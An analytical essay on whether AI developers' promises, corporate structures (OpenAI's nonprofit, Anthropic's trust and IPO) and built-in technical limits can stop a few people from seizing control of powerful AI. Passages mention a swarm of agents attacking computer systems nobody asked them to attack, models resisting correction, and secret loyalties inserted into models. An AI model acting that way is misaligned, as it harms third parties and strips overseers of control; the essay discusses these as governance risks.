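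OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains one of the oldest promises by an AI developer, and the one closest to giving up control. OpenAI worried that the last stage of the race to AGI would leave too little time for safety, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

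When OpenAI made this promise, it was a nonprofit laboratory with little to sell, so it had almost nothing to lose by making it. To keep the promise today, OpenAI would have to stop competing in the business that pays for everything it does.

The Charter gives no outsider the right to demand that OpenAI step aside. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival shared its values, took enough care and was close enough to success. Suppose that it judged honestly, and recognised each of these conditions 80% of the time when a rival met it. If its mistakes were independent, it would recognise all three only

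0.8³ ≈ 51%

of the time. A company that didn't want to stop would probably do worse. The clause also applies only if the rival gets close before OpenAI does. While several companies are almost level, each can say that it is as close as anyone else.

OpenAI has neither kept nor openly withdrawn its promise to step aside. It has not announced that any rival has met the Charter's conditions, and its website still carried the Charter in August 2026. But the principles Altman published in April leave the promise out. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside, though Altman wrote only that OpenAI expected to work with other AGI projects at times before going further.

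One respectable reason to drop OpenAI's clause promising to help a rival is that the help would increase the rival's lead over everyone else. Euronews quotes a blog post in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and concluded that the only solution was to share the technology widely, so that nobody had the ring. Someone who believes this shouldn't promise to help one project finish first. But OpenAI has not replaced the clause with anything as specific.

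The clause in OpenAI's Charter would have been of limited use in preventing one developer from having sole control of a powerful AI anyway, because it binds OpenAI only if another developer is ahead. If OpenAI built such an AI first, the Charter would commit it to use its influence for everyone's benefit and to avoid unduly concentrating power, but it doesn't name anyone with whom OpenAI would have to share control.

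### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model weights, reporting models' limitations and researching risks to society. The White House set no penalties and created no way to check whether the companies complied.

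In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording, and looked for answers in documents the companies had released by the end of 2024. A company got a point for a question only if its documents showed that it had done what the question asked.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six companies, which each scored at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on safety: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

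Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the commitment most relevant to who controls an AI. They scored 17% on average, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The score depended on whether a company had good cybersecurity for its weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. These measures would make it harder for one executive to take a model.

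However, a zero may mean only that a company kept quiet. Of the eight commitments, just one required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 70% chance that a company protects its weights properly, and that 70% of companies that do so would publish nothing about it. Companies that don't protect their weights have nothing to publish. After hearing nothing, the outsider should still put the chance at

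(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3) ≈ 0.62

which is only slightly lower than before. Wang and colleagues also point out that some of the companies mostly don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

A company could also earn points for work it would have done without any promise, such as paying outsiders to report security flaws. Few of the commitments required much of a company, and none required it to share control of anything. The scores therefore don't measure how many companies broke their word, but they do show that the public often couldn't tell whether a company had, even when the promises were well known and required little.

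*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including American courts' rules for sentencing software and the EU's AI Act. Rost considers the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments the weakest design of the six, but includes them because in practice they govern the most capable systems.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a promise that could have been expensive to keep. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards its models would need as they reached certain levels of ability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

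To comply with the policy, Anthropic developed filters that block dangerous questions about chemistry and biology, and it introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) says the cost was reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the policy's first version.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause. Firstpost reports that the company blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

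Anthropic also gave more detailed reasons. It had struggled to tell whether a model had reached a dangerous level. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. It had also hoped that such evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it mostly did not.

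Some of the later safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that nobody could yet protect model weights against the most capable state hackers. The company could have technically kept its promise by defining the later safeguards in a way that made them easy to meet. It said this would have gone against the spirit of the policy, and it announced the change instead. That was more honest than keeping an empty promise, and it let outsiders know that the commitment had changed.

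Its main argument was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace, according to a passage from the policy quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026).

An example with invented numbers shows what this argument needs. Suppose that whichever company leads the race might cause a disaster. The chance is 5% if the careful company leads and 15% if a rival does. If the careful company keeps going, it has a 50% chance of leading, and the overall risk is

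0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 15% = 10%

If it pauses, it makes its own AI safer and cuts its own 5% to 2%, but its chance of leading falls to 20%. The overall risk is then

0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 15% = 12.4%

so pausing makes things worse. But if the rivals' risk were 6%, pausing would reduce the total from 5.5% to 5.2%. With these numbers, the company should keep going only if its rivals' risk is above 7%. The argument therefore depends on how much more careful the company is than its rivals, and the company makes that judgement about itself. Its rivals can reason in the same way.

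Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a list of public safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and it grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes risk reports every three to six months, which outside experts must review in certain circumstances. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists three revisions between September 2023 and May 2025, and five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision may well improve a safety policy, but it makes the policy less useful as a promise.

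Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some of them concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

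Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends partly on what counts as breaking it. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it said that it had added the required safeguards whenever it was unsure whether a model had reached a threshold. So it seems to have withdrawn the promise before having to pause. But people who relied on the promise in 2023 expected it to hold under strong competition and government inaction, the same conditions Anthropic later gave as reasons for dropping it.

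This is a mild version of the type shift problem, and it happened even though Amodei was chief executive both when Anthropic made the promise and when it withdrew it.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

Myerson's model suggests that a company's staff might enforce a promise that attracted them to it. Amodei has written that many of Anthropic's recruits chose it because of some responsible practice. Yet staff did not prevent the change in February. On 9 September an Anthropic researcher resigned, fearing that the company was acting irresponsibly. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reported that the resignation got a lot of attention. Staff who resign can embarrass the leader but, like the members of a weak court, can't remove him.

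Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. He was worried because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought even one or two extra years before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

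Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei stressed that pacing "does not mean halting" training or technical progress.

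Altman quickly promised to let evaluators in too. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, said Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but thought the details needed work.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. A slowdown that applies to every company does the least harm to the one in front. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead. If every company moves at half speed, its rivals will take six months to reach where Anthropic is now, and Anthropic will still be ahead. If only Anthropic slows to half speed, its rivals will catch up in six months and then pass it. Amodei may be sincere, but his proposal is weak evidence that Anthropic would give up its lead.

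A joint slowdown could still expose companies to antitrust lawsuits. Amodei wrote that companies would need a limited exemption from antitrust law before they could discuss some safety matters. Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one, and a day later one of its executives confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued those companies and Musk's, accusing them of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want triple damages and rely almost entirely on the executives' public statements. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Even if the suit fails, it gives other companies a reason, or an excuse, to avoid such agreements.

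A smaller attempt at cooperation has failed too. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies came close to a deal to test each other's AI. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, says the deal collapsed after reaching the contract stage.

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. Each company promised four layers of checks:

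- controls that monitor its models during training and use
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it isn't legally binding, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it created no new regulatory requirements. The signers wrote that it might later make sense to put the accord's steps into law. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir attended but did not sign, though both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

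The outside auditor improves on the 2023 commitments, which had no system for checking whether companies kept them. But the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds.

OpenAI gave up more than it had to in September when it paused its most advanced training. It also ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, according to *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026). Despite the pause, OpenAI was still one of the three leading developers at the end of the year, though nobody could have been sure of that in September.

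In November, Amodei (2026) moved from voluntary steps to proposing legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and pace the development of the most advanced models. It would also create an enforcer that the company had not chosen, which every earlier promise lacked. Amodei still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

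Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This resembles the promise that Anthropic withdrew in February, but it is weaker because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which outsiders have no way to check. Under the earlier promise, outsiders could at least ask whether a model had passed a test or whether a safeguard was in place.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Taken literally, this promise would require the greatest sacrifice of any, because the company would have to abandon its main goal. But it covers only the loss of control to AI, and they named nobody who could decide when to stop or make OpenAI stop.

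### Restraint without binding promises

A pessimist could conclude from this record that companies keep their promises only when doing so requires little sacrifice. An optimist could reply that OpenAI paused training during a close race, and that Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model in 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, though it could have sold the model more widely.

Both are right about the facts, because they are looking at different things.

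| Step | Had the company promised it? | Likely cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds stricter safeguards | Yes | Moderate | Done in 2025 |
| Anthropic pauses if its safeguards fall behind | Yes | Possibly its place in the race | Withdrawn in 2026 |
| OpenAI stops competing and helps a safer rival | Yes | Most of its business | Never used, and missing from its 2026 principles |
| Anthropic limits the release of Mythos | Apparently not | Lost sales | Done in 2026 |
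| OpenAI pauses its most advanced training | Apparently not | Lost time | Done in 2026 |

Companies have sometimes held back even when it hurt them, but apparently because they chose to at the time, not because an earlier promise forced them to. They dropped or ignored the promises that would have hurt them most to keep. Five examples from two companies can't establish a rule, but they suggest that outsiders can learn more from who runs a company, and what those people currently think, than from what the company once wrote down. That is somewhat reassuring if the right people are in charge, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know what the company will do in five years.

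The voluntary pauses were also easier than relinquishment because the companies could reverse them. OpenAI could resume training whenever it chose, and Anthropic could release Mythos more widely. Both kept their weights, their compute and the right to retrain. The five would find it harder to change their minds if they transferred their model and destroyed their own copies.

None of these developers had a decisive lead. All of them had rivals close behind, investors to satisfy and a government that could still overrule them. It isn't obvious whether a developer with such a lead would be more or less likely to keep its promises. Anthropic said that it withdrew its promise because others would not stop. A company with no serious rivals would not have that reason, and it could pause for a year and still be ahead. But it would also depend less on the staff, customers and officials who made broken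 promises embarrassing in 2026, so it might have much less to fear from breaking its own.

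## Whether company structures can remove control from its holder

A company's leaders can usually withdraw a policy they wrote. Doing so would be harder if someone else had the legal power to dismiss them or veto the change. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all tried to set up a check of this kind using ordinary company and charity law.

### Four legal devices

A company's board of directors hires and dismisses its chief executive, so most structures meant to remove control from whoever holds it change who chooses the directors or what the directors may consider.

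A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls the company. A charity has no shareholders, and its directors usually choose their own successors. A *public benefit corporation* has shareholders, but its directors must balance profit against a public purpose in its charter. Special voting shares give their holders more votes than their investment would, or the right to choose particular directors. An independent trust can hold such shares, so that people with no money in the company choose some of its directors.

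OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and the usual rules there are roughly as follows.

| Device | Who can dismiss the leaders | Who can change the rule | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit parent | The charity's board, directly or by replacing the company's directors | The charity's board, under the supervision of the state's attorney general | The attorney general, and sometimes a director or donor |
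| Public benefit corporation | A board that shareholders elect | The board and a majority of shareholder votes | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
| Special voting shares | A board that the holders of these shares may largely choose | The board and shareholders, usually only if the holders agree | Shareholders, if the company breaks its charter |
| Independent trust | A board that the trustees partly choose | Whoever the trust agreement names, such as a large majority of shareholders | Whoever the trust agreement names |

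A public benefit corporation gives its directors more freedom to consider the public interest, but little more duty to do so. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis says Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him unfit to run it. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public interest too. But members of the public can't sue directors who neglect it. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can. If its shares trade on a stock exchange, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%. Judges also won't rule against directors if they made an informed decision, had no personal interest in it, and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve.

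This device would therefore help five people share control if they wanted to and feared that their investors would object, but it would do little to make them share it otherwise. A company can also change its purpose. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic promised in its 2021 charter to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions use different wording. That change looks harmless, but a company could make a worse one in the same way.

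### An early argument about one person controlling AI

OpenAI's founders argued about sole control of AI long before they had built a powerful system. They had started OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, but by 2017 they thought they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money. Emails made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that Musk, then its main funder, wanted to run that company. He told the others that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly. He had in mind a board of about 12 people, or perhaps 16 if the board ended up deciding the fate of the world.

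On 20 September 2017 OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, replied for himself and Greg Brockman that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said that he didn't want it, but Sutskever thought the negotiations had shown how much control mattered to him. They all feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an AI dictatorship, and Sutskever saw no sense in guarding against that with a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. In the same email Sutskever asked Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him.

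In early 2018, Musk proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or folding OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). He was offering to take control first and share it later. His colleagues Altman, Brockman and Sutskever needed his money, but they didn't rely on the offer. They refused, and Musk left the board. It was a good moment to refuse because Musk could not yet build a powerful AI without people like them.

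In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit's board. The board's members owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors, and most held no shares.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The board used its power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Investors and staff had no vote.

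Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive within five days of the board dismissing him. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable shares, pressed for his return, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its technology, so it could have rebuilt much of the company without the board. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman kept a seat.

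The law professor Jesse Fried, who studied the case with Idan Reiter, thinks the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). He notes that they had decided they couldn't trust Altman to run a safe company, but Altman stayed, most of them left, and several researchers who cared most about safety later left too.

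So the board had the legal right to remove the leader but not the practical power. OpenAI's staff and its main supplier had that power, much like the court of supporters in Myerson's model, and used it to protect the leader. Powerful AI could strengthen or weaken a board, depending on whether the board or the chief executive controls the AI and the data centres. A board that controlled them could dismiss a chief executive without fearing that everyone would leave, if the AI could do the employees' work.

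### What OpenAI's nonprofit kept

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to become a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. It changed the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The attorneys general supervise charities in their states and could have sued to stop the conversion.

OpenAI completed a revised restructuring that October. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares but kept the power to appoint all the company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions on safety, including the release of a model. The attorneys general attached conditions to their approval, so OpenAI would have to deal with those officials before weakening these rules.

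Gioino reports Fried's doubts about how much this will restrain the company. Nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, so if the company's directors did something wrong, much the same people would have to remove them. Fried also says Altman selected the current board, and thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. The Foundation's power could matter more under different directors, for better or worse.

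### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of "stealing a charity". He asked for $150 billion, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. At the trial, former directors testified that Altman had misled them.

On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted this advisory verdict at once and dismissed his claims. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had broken its obligations as a charity. Musk said he would appeal. (The appeal that his company xAI brought against OpenAI is a separate case about trade secrets.)

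Time limits on lawsuits can make a promise harder to enforce in court. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so he could complain only about harm after August 2021. OpenAI had created its for-profit arm two years before that. Musk testified that he did not grasp the full extent of the change until 2023, but OpenAI argued that someone so close to the company should have known sooner. If a company moves away from its purpose in small steps, the time to sue might therefore run out before outsiders agree that anything has gone wrong.

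Musk was also ill-suited to enforce the promise, because he ran a competitor and had once wanted to control OpenAI himself. He could sue only because he had given OpenAI about $38 million. Ordinary members of the public could not have brought the case, even though OpenAI says it exists for their benefit.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google

After Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind from its founders in 2014, DeepMind's leaders negotiated for years to gain independence through a separate legal structure. They argued that a single corporation shouldn't control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that one of their ideas was a form of company that nonprofits use. Google ended the talks that spring, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

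Google owned all of DeepMind and paid for its researchers and computers, so it could refuse to make DeepMind independent. The founders had far more bargaining power before the sale, when Google still wanted to buy the company. Independence might not have spread control very widely either. If DeepMind's leaders had chosen the new board, control would have passed from Google's executives to DeepMind's own.

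### Anthropic's trust before it sold shares to the public

Anthropic's seven co-founders, all of whom had worked at OpenAI, created the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, shortly before Altman's dismissal. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust has room for five trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The trustees choose new trustees. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors, and the number rises over time to a majority.

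The trustees can't directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to appoint directors willing to dismiss him.

In practice the trust's majority was easy to lose. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust made up most of the board. One of them resigned in May, according to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor. That left three directors from the trust and three elected by shareholders. The trust had not filled the vacancy by 7 October, when loops (2026) described the arrangement in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote if the board was tied, so for more than four months he could have broken a tie about his own future, unless some other rule excluded him.

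Nobody outside the company knew exactly how others could override the trustees. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier charter, found that changing the terms on the trust required a set supermajority of votes. Gioino reports that a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors. By October the charter didn't include this power, and loops presumed it was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hasn't published.

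Fried likes this "kill switch" because trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid extreme decisions. That is a sensible way to protect investors, but the trustees would be most useful to the public when they wanted to stop something very profitable, which is also when investors would have most reason to remove them.

### What the public offering changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Founder LLC, a new company whose members are the seven co-founders, now holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Founder LLC decides by majority, so any four of the seven can direct its vote (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

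The founders' share of the votes doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings that add up to about 1.7 billion shares. At the offering price of $83, those were worth about $141 billion, or roughly an eighth of the company.

The trust elects four of the seven directors. For one of those four seats, it nominates the director but can't appoint or remove them without the consent of the board's nominating committee, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The article expects the founders to control that committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario Amodei's sister, has a seat on it.

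Suppose the trustees wanted to dismiss Dario Amodei. They could replace three directors with people who agreed with them, but they would need a fourth vote. The director in the special seat might support Amodei, and the trustees could not remove that director without the committee's consent. The founders can also elect only three directors, so neither side can take over the board alone. This does limit the founders, but a deadlock would leave Amodei in his job as chief executive.

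The power to override the trust seems to have moved as well. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees can now overrule the trust together. Employees get votes on certain special matters, mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If the trustees tried to remove the founders, the founders could therefore ask employees to help overrule them, much as nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board in 2023.

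Once most of the founders have gone, their special share disappears, and thezvi expects the trust to run the company from then on. But the founders may well still be there when Anthropic builds a powerful AI, if it ever does, so the trust might not take over until after the most important decision has been made.

The choice of trustees also matters. In August there were only three: Neil Buddy Shah, who works on global health, Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank. Kingston thought the trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but the risk of losing control of AI less well. thezvi calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A central banker and a security expert may be quite good choices for deciding the narrower question of whether a few people should keep control of a model, but they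 would still need technical advice from people they were not supervising.

Going public made it easier for shareholders to sue Anthropic over its public purpose. Before, they needed to own 2% of the company, worth about $22 billion at the offering price. Now they need $2 million in shares, about 24,000 at that price, which many investment funds and some individuals could afford. But they would have to show a serious breach, and most people who buy shares want profits.

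### Whether owners and courts can undo any rule

A sceptic can object that a company's owners and directors will find a way round almost any rule they impose on themselves. A board can ask shareholders to change the charter, and a nonprofit with the power to enforce a promise can decide not to enforce it. Judges are also reluctant to stop a company from doing what its board and all its owners want.

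Fried and Reiter's study describes how Unilever accepted an independent board at Ben & Jerry's when it bought the ice cream maker in 2000. The board could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission, and its members chose their own successors. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of its Israeli partner. Boycotts, lawsuits and losses for Unilever followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the independent directors had tried to prevent. They sued, but a judge declined to block the deal. Unilever later separated its ice cream business from the rest of the company.

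A rule that requires a company to destroy something valuable would be especially hard to keep. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. If its charter required it to delete its best model, its suppliers would have a strong reason to ask a court to block the deletion. A government that relied on the model might also intervene.

Such rules are harder to undo when outsiders have their own legal rights. OpenAI's directors wanted to end the nonprofit's control, its investors had no reason to object, and the nonprofit's board was unlikely to resist. OpenAI dropped that plan after negotiating with two state officials it could neither appoint nor dismiss. This is the best evidence in the record that an outside veto can work, although the officials let OpenAI have most of what it wanted.

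More vetoes give more protection, but only if their holders are independent of one another. Suppose a company needs the consent of three outsiders to change a rule, and each has a 30% chance of giving in. If they decide independently, the chance that all three give in is

0.3³ = 2.7%

If the same threat or bribe would sway all of them, it is still close to 30%. Three officials from different countries would probably be more independent than three trustees who chose one another.

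A company could also give an outsider a large block of shares that would carry votes only if the company broke its promise. A court would probably respect this arrangement, because the outsider would already be a part-owner. But if breaking the promise made the company far more valuable, the outsider would profit too, and might agree not to use the votes. An outsider with no financial stake would be harder to buy off, but might watch the company less closely.

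*Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) discusses James Madison's warning that "parchment barriers" would not stop people who wanted more power. The American founders tried to make ambitious people check each other by giving them separate powers. By that standard, a trustee who can only vote on directors is a weak check on a chief executive who controls a data centre, but would be a stronger one if they also held part of the authorisation needed to retrain the model.

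Courts are also slow. Musk filed his federal lawsuit in August 2024 and lost 21 months later, not counting any appeal. A developer whose AI was improving fast could gain a decisive lead in that time. An injunction can take effect within days, but someone still has to carry it out.

### Sharing money without sharing votes

*The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford, is the best worked-out plan for sharing the wealth from AI with the public. An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they became enormous relative to the world economy. The rates rise in brackets, like income tax. In the report's example, a company owes nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

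If world output were $100 trillion, the 20% bracket would start at $1 trillion of profit. A company that made $3 trillion in a year would owe, in billions of dollars,

0.01 × 900 + 0.20 × 2,000 = 9 + 400 = 409

or about 14% of its profit. Nearly all of it comes from the 20% bracket.

Companies might sign because the promise costs little in advance. If a company thinks it has a 1% chance of ever making such a profit, the expected cost of that year's payment is about $4 billion, and it gets the goodwill at once. The clause still faces the power shift problem, because payment falls due when the company is most able to refuse. It also depends on profit, which a company can keep low by spending its income on more chips, so it could become dominant and owe nothing. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of nearly $17 billion. Even if a company paid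 in full, the recipients would have no say over what its AI did.

Three further plans were under discussion in October 2026. VandeHei and Allen report that about 20% of Anthropic's shares are now meant for the public good, counting the 5% for its public benefit fund and earlier pledges by founders and employees. But the fund's shares have no votes, according to thezvi. The founders' giving doesn't transfer votes either. If all seven founders gave away 80% of their shares, they would own less than 3% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the votes.

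Musk promised every American child one share of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in 2027. The gift would be worth about $10.5 billion, or roughly 0.6% of the company. Even voting together, the children or their parents could not outvote Musk, who kept control of SpaceX when it sold shares to the public. Musk called the gift the "first of many" but did not explain how he would distribute it.

Altman has suggested that the US government hold 5% of OpenAI. The shares would go into a national investment fund, which might pay its returns to citizens as Alaska's oil fund does. The plan would probably need the approval of Congress. The Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, so the government could not use its shares to choose any of them. It could, however, sue OpenAI for neglecting its purpose as a public benefit corporation, which requires a stake of at least 2%. This would be a modest power,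 and the government already has stronger ones as a regulator.

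## Whether technical limits can bind a developer and be checked

When a developer breaks a promise, a trustee or a judge has to notice and act. A limit built into the technology might work without them. The AI could refuse to help its own developer seize power, or the chips could be built to require outside approval before anyone trains a new model on them. These are the most practical candidates for the foreclosure guarantees that Patell and Guest describe. But people who don't trust the developer also need a way to check that the limits exist and still work.

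### An AI that refuses its own developer

A model specification affects a model through training. The developer turns the document into examples of good and bad behaviour, adjusts the weights until the model tends towards the good behaviour, and then tests it. Most developers also monitor requests to catch some that the model should have refused. If all this worked, the five could order their model to plan a coup and get no help, no matter how many copies they ran.

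Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 tells Claude not to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The rule is absolute for attempts to seize extreme control over society, the armed forces or the economy. In less extreme cases, Claude has to judge whether power is legitimate. It should consider whether people are gaining the power by methods widely accepted as fair, whether courts, elections and other checks can still restrain them, and whether they are acting openly.

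Under the same document, Claude should not resist retraining or shutdown. If Anthropic's official processes were engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping but still not deceive or sabotage anyone. Anthropic has a good reason for this, because it can't be sure that training gave Claude the intended values, and a badly trained model that fought correction would be dangerous. But a model that followed the constitution perfectly would refuse to help the five take over a country, and would then let them retrain it into one that would help.

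A rule about legitimacy also leaves a lot to the judgement of the model and of whoever wrote the rule. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, who led the work on the Windfall Clause, and three co-authors propose a more external standard, the law, which a developer did not write and cannot amend alone. They want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break a core set of laws, even on the orders of the people they work for. Forethought makes a similar recommendation, but notes that it isn't clear how an AI should interpret the law when parties make contradictory claims about it, as they might after a disputed election. Forethought also wants a separate rule against helping to insert a secret loyalty, because doing so may be legal.

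It also recommends rules for governments that buy military AI. No single person should be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup, so orders would pass through several officials or need several approvals. The armed forces would also buy from more than one AI developer, making it harder for one company's chief executive to control all of the military's AI through secret loyalties.

### Where such rules can fail

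Training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow its specification. The specification may not cover the case, the training may have worked badly, and people who try hard enough can still get current models to break their rules. Much of the work of seizing power also looks like ordinary work, such as lobbying, which is legal, or searching for flaws in software, which a company has to do before it can fix them.

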